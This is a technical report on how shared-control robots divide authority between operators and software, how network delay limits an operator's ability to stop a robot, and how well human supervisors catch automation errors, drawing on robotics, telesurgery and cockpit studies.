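Zhou and colleagues' system, SAPS, combines the operator's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It mixes the two only after the model has produced its action, so it doesn't need to infer a goal. Zhou and colleagues tested three rules:

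- takeover, where α falls to 0 whenever the operator moves the stick;
- equal blending, where α is 0.5 whenever the operator moves the stick;
- cosine blending, where α depends on the angle θ between the two commands, by the formula α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

Under all three rules, α is 1 when the operator gives no input. Letting go of the stick, which stops the arm in ordinary direct teleoperation, therefore gives the model full control of the arm, even if the operator has only paused to think. The gripper has a separate rule, under which the model on the physical robot must wait five seconds before it can undo the operator's opening or closing of the fingers.

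The cosine rule gives the operator almost all the control in a direct conflict and splits it equally at right angles. At smaller angles, it gives the model most of the control. If the operator steers 45 degrees away from the model's direction, α is about 0.99 and the gripper follows the model almost exactly. An operator who wants a slightly different path therefore has to exaggerate the command. When the two commands are equal in size, steering 80 degrees away from the model's direction turns the gripper only about 18 degrees from it.

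Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also tried it on a physical arm that they watched through a webcam. The tasks on the physical arm were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

| | Model alone | Direct teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, physical arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
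| Workload, simulation | n/a | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Workload, physical arm | n/a | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

This is good evidence that assistance can strengthen the operator's position. The model rarely finished these tasks alone, so the operator's corrections must have made most of the difference between 8% and 77%. Operators finished the assigned task more than twice as often as by hand, while using the stick for less than half the time. On the physical arm, the most successful rule was takeover, which gives the operator's movements full weight.

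Equal blending did not reduce workload in simulation, probably because one task required the operator to move steadily against the model, and at α = 0.5 two equal and opposite commands cancel out. On the physical arm, an expert user with quadriplegia succeeded as often with the system as without it and finished 15.5% faster, but he found direct teleoperation less demanding and ranked it first.

The Xbox-controlled arm sets its weights from the entropy of the software's beliefs about the goal. Ĥ is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when the software is certain. The control method, model predictive control, plans several steps ahead, chooses the sequence with the lowest cost, and repeats this as new input arrives. For position, the cost at each step is essentially

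Ĥ · |p − p_user|² + (1 − Ĥ) · Σ b(g) · |p − g|²

where p is the gripper's position, p_user is the position the operator has commanded and g is the position of a possible goal. The first term penalises distance from the operator's command and the second penalises distance from the likely goals. Setting aside the speed and safety limits, the lowest cost lies at a weighted average of the operator's position and the belief-weighted average of the goals, so the software's share is 1 − Ĥ.

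Suppose two vials stand 20 cm apart, the operator has commanded the position of the intact one, and the software assigns a belief of 0.8 to the cracked one. Ĥ is then 0.72, so α is 0.28, whereas the simple confidence rule would set it to 0.8. The gripper settles about 4 cm short of the intact vial. If the belief rises to 0.99, α becomes 0.92 and the gripper settles less than 2 cm from the cracked vial.

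α also depends on the number of candidate objects. With six objects, a belief of 0.8 in one and the rest spread evenly over the others gives α = 0.54. A technician who adds four harmless objects to a scene with two can therefore nearly double the software's share, even though its belief in the operator's goal is still 0.8.

The 20 participants in this study picked items from a tote that held six possible goals. They took an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds under two other forms of shared autonomy, and used at least 60% less joystick input. The software took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in a target. The study did not test plain teleoperation, and the paper doesn't report how often the software settled on the wrong item. The speed therefore shows that the inference usually worked, but it reveals little about what happens when the inference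 fails.

*SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) bases the weight on how well the software can locate an object. The robot is an arm on a suspended platform steadied by propellers, and the operator feels forces through a second arm. A neural network estimates where a valve is and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty stays below a threshold, a virtual fixture pulls the robot's arm towards the valve with half the weight. If it rises above the threshold, the fixture switches off and the operator works alone. A display shows the operator the current authority and confidence, and a foot pedal lets them change the authority themselves.

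The software's share is thus either 0 or 0.5. Lee and colleagues write α for the human's share, so their values are 1 and 0.5. At 0.5, if both sides pull with equal stiffness, the arm settles midway between the operator's target and the software's. The operator can still reach an object 20 cm from the one the software has chosen, but has to aim 20 cm past the wanted object, which is awkward.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of teleoperation used the robot to grasp the valve. With the guide, they all succeeded, in an average of 62 seconds. With only a video stream, 87% succeeded, in 160 seconds. During a simulated perception failure, 40% succeeded with a version that lacked the uncertainty check and kept its guide on. The full system switched the guide off, and everybody succeeded.

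The imitation failure shook the guide ten times a second, which any operator would notice. A guide that pulled smoothly towards the wrong place would be a harder test. More importantly, uncertainty about where a valve is does not indicate which valve the operator wants, so the software could locate the wrong valve to the millimetre and keep pulling towards it.

In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the operator's whole command and add a small learned correction to it. They trained the correction in simulation with a simulated operator, which they built from less than five minutes of real teleoperation. Sixteen people used it to mesh gears, thread nuts and insert pegs with clearances under a millimetre, and success at threading nuts rose by up to 30%. The software steadied the gripper above the peg and let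 the user decide when to grasp it.

The operator's authority over larger choices depends on how big the software's adjustments can get. In a hypothetical task with two vials 20 cm apart, software that can shift the operator's commanded position by at most 5 mm can't redirect the gripper from one vial to the other. If the operator commands a velocity instead, small adjustments can add up over time and move the gripper much further.

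### Confidence or decision points

Confidence-based rules give the software more weight as it becomes surer of the goal. Oh and colleagues instead trained their software to follow the operator's command at decision points, where the plans for different goals diverge, by penalizing it when the robot's motion departed from that command. Elsewhere, they penalized departures from the best plan for the operator's true goal, which they revealed after each run.

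Far from the bench, the plans for reaching the two vials both lead straight ahead. A confidence-based rule gives little help there because the goal is still unclear, even though help would do no harm. By the time the paths separate, software following this rule may assign a probability of 0.8 to the wrong vial and take most of the control. A decision-point rule helps on the straight part and leaves the choice to the operator where the paths separate.

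Results with simulated operators were encouraging. One operator misjudged the object's position, and its successes rose from 3 of 15 runs to 8. Another headed straight for the goal. Assistance trained without the rule was slightly worse than none for this operator, and the robot hit the obstacle in 9 of 15 runs.

The decision-point rule can also fail, because the software can miss a decision when it is confident of the goal. If it holds a belief of 0.99 that the goal is the cracked vial, it takes control, just as it would under a confidence-based rule. Both rules protect the operator while the software is unsure, but not reliably when it is confident and wrong. A cap on α or a full takeover by the operator therefore matters more than the choice between the two rules.

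For items in a tote, the software's share of control should probably depend on its confidence, since a wrong pick wastes a few seconds. But if a row of the inventory contains a consequential decision, the software should keep its share low until the operator has chosen, even when its confidence is high. The same robot could reasonably use both rules.

### What to ask for

The assessor should first ask what sets α. It could be goal confidence, distance, agreement or perception, and each can fail in its own way. The operator may also set it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjusted how control of an assistive arm was shared, and all arrived at a setting. According to Zhou and colleagues, some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

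The range matters at least as much as the source, and it should include the value when nobody touches the controls. The assessor should also check what the manufacturer means by α. A value of 0.8 could be the human's share, as in Lee and colleagues' paper, or the size of a correction, as in Sha and colleagues'. In the paper on the Xbox-controlled arm, α is a smoothing factor in the goal inference.

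Then comes the behaviour under disagreement, which the rules above handle very differently:

| What sets the software's share | Range | Operator and software in direct opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Stick movement, takeover | 0 or 1 | Robot follows the operator |
| Stick movement, equal blending | 0.5 or 1 | Equal commands cancel out |
| Angle between the commands | 0.002 to 0.998, or 1 without input | Robot follows the operator |
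| Distance to the goal | 0.16 to 1 | Operator can reverse it only in about the first half |
| Entropy of goal beliefs | 0 to 1 | Robot settles nearer the software's target as belief firms |
| Perception uncertainty | 0 or 0.5 | Robot follows the operator or settles midway |

If the manufacturer can't answer, a log may be enough. The assessor needs the operator's command, the software's command and the final output at each moment. Along any one direction, the blending formula then gives

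α = (a_user − a_output) / (a_user − a_robot)

If the operator commands +1 to the right, the software commands −1, and the gripper moves at −0.6, then α is 1.6 divided by 2, or 0.8. α can't be calculated when the two commands are equal, so only entries where they differ are useful. If α is above 1 or below 0, or differs between directions on a robot that supposedly uses a single weight, something else has changed the command, most likely a virtual wall or a safety filter.

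## Measuring delay and what it hands to the machine

Even when the robot gives the operator's command full weight, the command can arrive too late. If the operator at the laboratory bench sees the gripper heading for the cracked vial and pulls the stick away, the robot may follow the command exactly, but only after its fingers have closed. The assessor therefore needs to know both α and the round-trip delay, which is the time between an operator's input and when the operator sees its effect. Published figures can leave out more than half of this delay.

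### Where the delay comes from

When the operator moves the controller, the console reads and filters the movement, the network carries it to the robot, and the motors take time to follow. A camera then captures the result, an encoder compresses the picture, the network carries it back, and the console decodes and displays it. Distance affects only the two network steps.

In 2025, Wang, Ai and colleagues measured the delay around the whole loop of a surgical robot, the MP1000, with its console in Beijing and its arms about 3,000 km away (*Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*). The total delay averaged about 170 ms, of which the network contributed about 50 ms. The other 120 ms came from the robot and the video equipment, and most of it would remain if the surgeon sat in the next room. In a 2021 field test, *Social implementation of a remote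 surgery system in Japan*, the network delay between two hospitals 150 km apart was 4 ms, but a picture took 92 ms to get from the camera to the screen.

In *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke the delay down further during operations on 18 patients. The network took 38 ms on average, video encoding and decoding 20 ms, and the display 21 ms. The network delay rose from 17 ms at 450 km to 53 ms at 2,200 km, while the other two barely changed.

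*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) counts signal filtering and the arm's physical response, which is easy to forget, as parts of the delay. It warns that speeding up one part alone brings little overall improvement. An assessor can measure the total directly, without adding up the manufacturer's figures, by filming the operator's hand and the screen in one shot. A camera running at 240 frames per second gives the total to within about one frame, or 4 ms.

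An average also hides jitter, the variation in delay from one packet of data to the next. Jitter makes the delay harder for an operator to learn. Software can hold early packets in a buffer and release them at a steady rate, which makes the delay regular but longer. Video frames can also be lost before they reach the screen. At 30 frames per second, ten lost frames in a row hide a third of a second, and if the picture freezes while the arm is moving, the arm appears to have stopped.

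A short delay doesn't guarantee a usable picture or a working connection. The MP1000's software lowers the image quality when bandwidth falls, to keep the delay from growing. At 700 kilobits per second, surgeons struggled to identify tissue, so Wang, Ai and colleagues could not run their tests. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five operations with a delay of only about 12 ms, but in the first, a cable came loose and the bedside surgeon had to take over.

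### Moving and waiting

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the move-and-wait strategy without being told to. Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with one. As a rough rule, each wait adds one round-trip delay and one human reaction time. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay and needs eight waits, and the operator takes 0.2 seconds to react (invented figures). A delay of 378 ms adds about 5 seconds, and a delay of 2.6 seconds adds about 22 seconds.

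People have a strong habit of pausing when there is a delay. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* studied continuous movement with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, and had to impose a time limit and a set pace to keep people from pausing.

An operator who moves and then waits keeps control of every choice but takes longer to finish. This works only if the task allows waiting. *ExtremControl* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on several tasks, with ten trials of each, while raising the total delay from about 50 to 200 ms. The time to stack cubes, which stay still while the operator waits for the picture, rose from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. The share of ping-pong balls that the robot returned fell from 80% to 20%, because a ball keeps moving during the wait.

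Ground robots fall somewhere in between, because an operator can usually slow down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 ms. They drove more slowly and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. When each delay was compared with the next longer one, the first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity associated with mental workload changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, so the operators were probably working harder before their driving got significantly worse. The paper suggests a maximum delay of 400 ms because little changed between 400 and 500 ms, but ten people are too few for that lack of change to establish a limit.

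An automatic driver that doesn't slow down fares worse. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives in which a lane-keeping program steered from delayed pictures. The program kept its lane reliably until the one-way delay reached somewhere between 150 and 225 ms, and then its completion rate collapsed. These figures show how delay affects a controller that can neither pause nor anticipate, but they are poor evidence for where a human driver would fail, because no person took part.

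### How far the robot travels before a stop

To find out how much an operator can still prevent, the assessor can calculate how far the robot moves between an event and the moment a stop command takes effect. The picture of the event has to reach the operator, the operator has to react, and the command has to travel to the robot. The picture's journey and the command's journey together make up one round-trip delay:

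distance = speed × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

With a total delay of 378 ms and an assumed reaction time of 250 ms, a stop takes effect 628 ms after the event. A surgical tool moving at 20 mm/s travels about 13 mm in that time, and an arm moving at 100 mm/s travels about 63 mm. The table gives the same calculation for other delays, with the same assumed reaction time.

| Round-trip delay | Time before the stop takes effect | Distance at 20 mm/s | Distance at 100 mm/s |
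|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 ms | 5 mm | 25 mm |
| 78 ms | 328 ms | 7 mm | 33 mm |
| 170 ms | 420 ms | 8 mm | 42 mm |
| 378 ms | 628 ms | 13 mm | 63 mm |
| 2.6 seconds (the Moon) | 2,850 ms | 57 mm | 285 mm |

These distances leave out braking. They also assume that the operator reacts in 250 ms, which is about right for someone watching for one expected signal with a finger on the button. Recognizing that the gripper has turned towards the wrong vial could easily take a second, and at 378 ms of delay the faster arm would then travel 138 mm. At 78 ms of delay, the operator's reaction time accounts for more of the distance than the equipment does, so a faster network would help very little.

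### When a veto is useless

The same calculation shows whether the intervention window is long enough to use. Suppose the gripper turns towards the cracked vial when it is 60 mm away and moving at 100 mm/s. It will touch the glass in 600 ms. If the 378 ms delay splits evenly between picture and command, the turn appears on the screen after 189 ms, which leaves a window of 411 ms. The operator takes 250 ms to react and the command takes another 189 ms to arrive, so it reaches the gripper 28 ms after the gripper has touched the glass.

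At 20 mm/s, the gripper would take three seconds to reach the vial, and the operator would have about 2.6 seconds to judge the turn and press the button. The time the operator has to act here depends as much on the speed limit as on the network delay.

A timed veto, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, can fail in the same way. If the robot allows half a second for a veto and the delay is 378 ms, the operator has 122 ms left, which is too short for anyone to read the proposal and refuse it. The robot then works at level 7, where it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, even though the operator has a veto button. At level 5, where the robot waits for approval, the same delay slows the task, but the operator still decides whether the robot acts.

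Designers can easily fix this if the robot can wait safely. Even with a delay of 378 ms, the ten-second pause suggested for the bag robot's gripper would leave the operator more than nine seconds to respond. The robot could also start the countdown only once the console confirms that the proposal is on the screen. But if waiting is dangerous, as when a patient is bleeding, a longer countdown doesn't solve the problem.

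### Why long delays lead to supervisory control

If a robot has to respond faster than the delay and the operator's reaction time allow, its own software has to respond, which is why ROTEX had its fast control loop on board. Designers put force limits and collision checks on the robot, then the steering that depends on them, until the operator only sends goals. This series of sensible engineering decisions leads to supervisory control.

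Delay compensation can also change what the operator's commands do. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes two methods. In model-mediated teleoperation, the operator feels forces from a local model of the remote surroundings instead of waiting for the real ones, and the robot carries out only commands consistent with the model. In the other method, software estimates the robot's current position from old measurements and uses that estimate to enforce collision avoidance. If its model is wrong, either method could block a command that the operator has good reason to give. An assessor tracing commands should therefore list delay compensation among the steps that can alter them.

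Delay is a good reason to automate a reflex, but a weaker one to automate a choice. Two vials on a bench will still be there after a 2.6-second delay, so the operator can choose one and let the software limit the grip force. If the software also chooses the vial, the designers had another reason for automating that choice, such as saving time.

### What the surgical trials found

The strongest evidence that people can operate well from a distance comes from a randomised trial in *The BMJ*. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery to remove either a cancerous prostate or part of a kidney. The remote surgeons worked 1,000 to 2,800 km from their patients, with a mean network delay of 20.1 to 47.5 ms.

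All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure happened before anaesthesia, when equipment crushed a cable. The main analysis covered all 72 patients, using estimated outcomes for those who had withdrawn. In it, the success rate was 2 percentage points higher for remote surgery than for local surgery (95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 10 points lower, so remote surgery met their standard.

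Nine patients withdrew, four from the remote group and five from the local one, mostly because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in telesurgery. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. The surgical teams judged the operations by criteria set in advance, but they knew which were remote. At least one author was affiliated with the robot's manufacturer. None of the 32 remote operations failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%.

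The trial's delay figures cover only the network. It used the same model of robot as the Beijing tests, so if the rest of the equipment again added about 120 ms, the surgeons worked with a total delay of roughly 140 to 170 ms. A tool moving at 20 mm/s would travel about 3 mm farther in that time before a stop took effect. A second surgeon stood ready at a console in the operating room. The trial is good evidence that skilled surgeons keep effective control in planned operations at such delays, but it didn't test how quickly they could stop a mistake.

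*Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), presented to the American Surgical Association, tested longer delays. Surgeons at two universities 681 miles apart operated on cadavers at each other's sites, performing 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the colon. The robot had a delay of 50 ms and the fibre-optic network about 28 ms, and the experimenters added up to 300 ms to imitate a satellite link. Delay showed no association with a senior surgeon's ratings of the performances (p = 0.41) or with the operating surgeons' own workload scores (p = 0.47).

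The colon dissections got faster as the delay increased (p = 0.005), probably because of practice, which could also have hidden some harm from the delay. The ratings all lay between 4 and 5, so any difference would be hard to detect, and 26 operations are too few to rule out a moderate effect. More importantly, cadavers don't bleed, so the study didn't test delay during bleeding, when a surgeon has the least time to move and wait. Employees of Sovato Health, which provided the connection, and Virtual Incision, which makes the robot, co-wrote the study.

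### The dispute over 150 milliseconds

Surgeons often cite 150 ms as the longest tolerable delay. Stephen Bartlett, who led the cadaver study, told the University of Illinois Chicago's news service that this limit was "just conjecture" and that nobody had done real experiments on it. He had some grounds for calling it conjecture, but he was wrong that nobody had done real experiments.

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) had 34 people do four tasks with a surgical robot, such as moving rings between rods, at delays of 0 to 300 ms. The target moved back and forth by a centimetre twelve times a minute, roughly as an organ moves with breathing. Moving the rings took 40.7 seconds without delay, 47.0 seconds at 70 ms and 58.7 seconds at 150 ms. The researchers concluded that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable,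 partly because experienced robotic surgeons at 100 ms did about as well as less experienced people did without delay.

That comparison measures how skill changes with delay, but does not establish when surgery becomes dangerous. Only five participants had experience of robotic surgery. All participants also received the delays in ascending order, so practice may have masked part of the effect. Errors rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms, which suggests that participants protected their accuracy by slowing down.

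Other experiments give different limits because they don't measure the same thing. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* reviews a 2014 simulator experiment in which medical students scored their own performance. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* compared operating surgeons with the instructors who guided them from a second console.

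| Experiment | Delay tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nankaku and colleagues, moving target | 0–300 ms | Slower at 70 ms and again at 150 ms; errors climb steeply after 200 ms |
| 16 medical students on a simulator | 0–1,000 ms | Ideal below 200 ms, possibly acceptable to 500 ms, quite difficult from 800 ms |
| Two-console study | 0–200 ms | At 200 ms, instructors rate it 3 out of 5 and operating surgeons 4.3 |
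| Wang, Ai and colleagues, live pigs | 170–320 ms | Surgeons finish every task, with more effort and time pressure at 320 ms |
| Bartlett and colleagues, cadavers | 78–378 ms | No link with rated performance |

Most of these results are compatible. A delay of 150 ms can slow a surgeon down without causing more errors, and a surgeon can find an operation harder at 320 ms but still finish it. Surgeons have also operated on patients at delays above 150 ms. In *Application of 5G technology to conduct tele-surgical robot-assisted laparoscopic radical cystectomy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report removing a patient's bladder with an average total delay of 254 ms, and the patient recovered well.

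The pig experiments come closest to testing an emergency. Surgeons stopped bleeding from a deliberately ruptured kidney vein and a ruptured pelvic artery, but the experimenters varied bandwidth in those tests, not delay. So none of these experiments establishes how much delay a surgeon can tolerate during heavy bleeding. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a surgical journal, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about tolerable delay go beyond the evidence, which seems fair for unplanned events.

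An assessor shouldn't apply a single delay threshold to a whole robot, because a delay of 900 ms may be harmless in one row of the inventory and unacceptable in the next. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that leads instruments through blood vessels. In the slowest condition, commands took a median of 392 ms to arrive and pictures 523 ms to come back, but operators could pause and leave the wire where it was. They reached the target in eight of nine attempts, and the researchers attributed the other attempt to a robot malfunction.

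### Showing the operator a forecast

A predictive display is meant to remove the wait by showing an estimate of the present scene instead of the delayed one. Sheridan (1984) described an early version that drew a computer model of the arm over the delayed video. The model moved as soon as the operator moved the controls, and the real arm caught up with it on the screen. The display shortened many tasks considerably at delays of one to three seconds.

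*Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (Black, Tirindelli and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to medical scanning. The robot first swept the ultrasound probe over the patient and stored the images. As the operator then moved the controller, software cut a new slice through the stored images to preview the delayed picture. Among 15 volunteers, this preview completely offset round-trip delays of up to one second, as measured by effort and completion time, but simulated touch without the preview did not.

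Forecasting a whole street is harder. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested how well five publicly released video-generating models could predict the next eight frames, about half a second, of simulated driving. None combined low error, stable predictions and enough speed to keep up with the camera. The researchers didn't adapt the models to driving, so specialised models may well do better, and they didn't test any of the models with human operators.

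A better forecast would not shorten the stopping distance when something unexpected happens. Software can predict where the arm will go because it knows the operator's commands, but it can't show a child who stepped out from behind a pillar 200 ms ago until the camera's picture of the child arrives. With a 378 ms delay and the assumed reaction time, the arm moving at 100 mm/s still travels 63 mm before it stops.

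A forecast can also mislead the operator. If the display shows an empty path because the software expected one, the operator is judging the software's guess, much as the operator of Arm A did with the diagram of the vials. Sheridan's display avoided most of this problem because it left the real video visible and predicted only the arm. An assessor should check whether the operator can tell predicted parts from observed ones.

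### What delay takes by itself

Delay by itself prevents the operator from correcting anything that begins and ends within the round trip plus a human reaction time. It also makes the rest of the work slower and often more tiring. An operator who can pause the robot can still make every choice that can wait, such as which vial to select, because delay alone doesn't transfer those choices to the machine.

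Suppose two robot arms both have a delay of 378 ms. One stops above each vial until the operator approves the grasp, and the other grasps the vial its software selects as soon as it arrives. The first operator can refuse a cracked vial every time, while the second may have only a few hundredths of a second to object. The network is the same in both cases, so the second operator's loss of authority comes from letting the arm grasp without waiting for approval.

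## Testing whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

An operator who has time to refuse a cracked vial may still not notice the crack, and a pause before each grasp protects very little if the operator approves nearly everything. The assessor therefore also has to find out how often operators catch the software's errors.

Suppose the software at the bench labels the cracked vial as intact. One operator sees what looks like a crack on the video but approves the grasp because of the label. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Another operator doesn't look at the video at all, because the last 300 labels were right. Researchers call this complacency. A third operator looks up when an alarm sounds, can't tell which vials the arm has already moved, and hasn't steered it by hand for months. This is the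 out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has to take over has lost track of the situation or no longer has the skill to deal with it. A log of approvals and broken vials would not distinguish between these operators, although each needs a different remedy.

### Why monitoring is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people struggle to supervise machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

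Taking over is difficult because physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when to act and how strongly, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. Yet the operator takes over when something unusual is happening, and so needs more skill than normal. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

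Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Also, if the designers installed the software because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no better standard to check it against and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for some of the decisions in an inventory. Human checking is most useful where the operator has independent evidence. A person can often see a crack in a vial as well as software can, but can't check in real time whether a path for seven joints is the best one.

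Operators can become complacent well within half an hour, because when they are busy they check what seems worth checking. After 300 correct labels, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, suggested that people also form a fixed view of a machine when they first use it, and that every similar encounter reinforces it. If so, a machine that errs at a constant rate should make people more complacent than one whose error rate keeps changing.

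Operators show automation bias when they rely on the machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence themselves. They may skip the other evidence, or look at it but discount it or fail to take it in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people also follow wrong advice because they consider the system's judgement better than their own.

### The cockpit experiments

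The experiments that started this research used simulated cockpits on desktop computers. *Automation*, Skitka's NASA report from the late 1990s, describes one that Skitka also published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

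Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none. Skitka counts both kinds of error as automation bias, but missing an unannounced event is closer to complacency as defined here. Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

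On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors. An operator who says the software is often wrong may therefore still follow it, and an assessor can't replace a test by asking operators how much they trust the software.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested complacency in 24 adults, who steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and the participants had to catch those the software missed. The software caught 14 faults in every block for some participants, caught nine in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and nine for the rest.

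When the software's reliability alternated, people caught more than 80% of the faults the software missed after the fourth block. They caught far fewer when it stayed constant, and it made no significant difference whether the constant rate was nine or 14. The experimenters switched the monitoring software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not reach the other group's level.

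Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, people detected the automation's failures less well when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected faults very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

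None of these experiments involved a robot. The complacency result probably applies to operators who have other work to do, such as running a second arm or talking to a colleague, and much less to someone who watches one arm for a few minutes. Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, found a similar pattern with robots. Participants missed more of the robot's errors when the task was complex. The robot operator's job is also harder, since an operator checking for a crack may have only blurred, delayed video, whereas the cockpit gauges were always right and easy to read.

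### Errors people see and errors they miss

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) had 13 people use a remote arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes by direct teleoperation, shared control and supervisory control. In shared control, they moved the arm near an object or box and pressed a button to let the software do the precise grasping or placing. In supervisory control, they confirmed the software's actions and could take over. The software made no mistakes in the first part of the study.

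| Reliable software | Direct teleoperation | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload score | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Time spent looking at relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Physical engagement | 76% | 82% | 19% |

Twelve of the 13 preferred supervisory control, even though they watched less and were less ready to act.

In the second part, the experimenters added one to three errors to each trial of six actions. The arm might go for the wrong object or box, miss a grasp, or put an object down in the wrong spot. The operator could correct an error only before confirming the grasp or placement. Out of 78 trials in each mode, five failed under shared control and seven under supervisory control. Some participants said they felt better able to detect errors under shared control, but the difference in failures could easily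 be chance, so it doesn't confirm their impression.

This is good evidence that people can supervise an arm and catch its mistakes. However, the software got between a sixth and a half of its actions wrong, so operators had good reason to keep checking. The study didn't test whether they would catch an error that occurred once in 500 actions. Even when errors were frequent, five participants preferred supervisory control, while five preferred direct teleoperation. Twelve were more willing to use the software if it fumbled a grasp than if it chose the wrong object, because a fumble took less effort to fix. At a bench with a cracked vial, though, the effort needed to fix an error doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it could do.

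Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied 27 people who supervised a robot exploring four simulated tunnels in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The run stopped when they intervened, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

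Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. The robot did not explore a significantly larger area after novices intervened than when it was left alone (p = 0.13), whereas it explored more after the other groups intervened. An assessor who only counted interventions would have missed this difference and rated the novices as alert supervisors. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trouble spot. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage where it was likely to struggle.

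The novices were also as confident as the experienced operators. Their average rating was 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. The evidence about expertise is weaker than it looks because there were only five experienced operators, and the statistical tests appear to treat all 108 runs as independent even though each person contributed four. This would make the p-values for differences between groups too small.

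The most important result for operator authority comes from the third tunnel. There the robot didn't get stuck until late in the run, when it reached an intersection and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot covered more ground alone than with human help.

A robot that has made a bad choice may keep moving normally, so it is harder to notice than one that has stopped against a wall. For example, a gripper moving towards a cracked vial looks just like one moving towards an intact vial. A test that uses only jams and dropped objects will probably overstate how well operators catch wrong decisions. Bainbridge raised a related problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, and argued that automatic systems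 should "fail obviously".

### Surgeons and other clinicians

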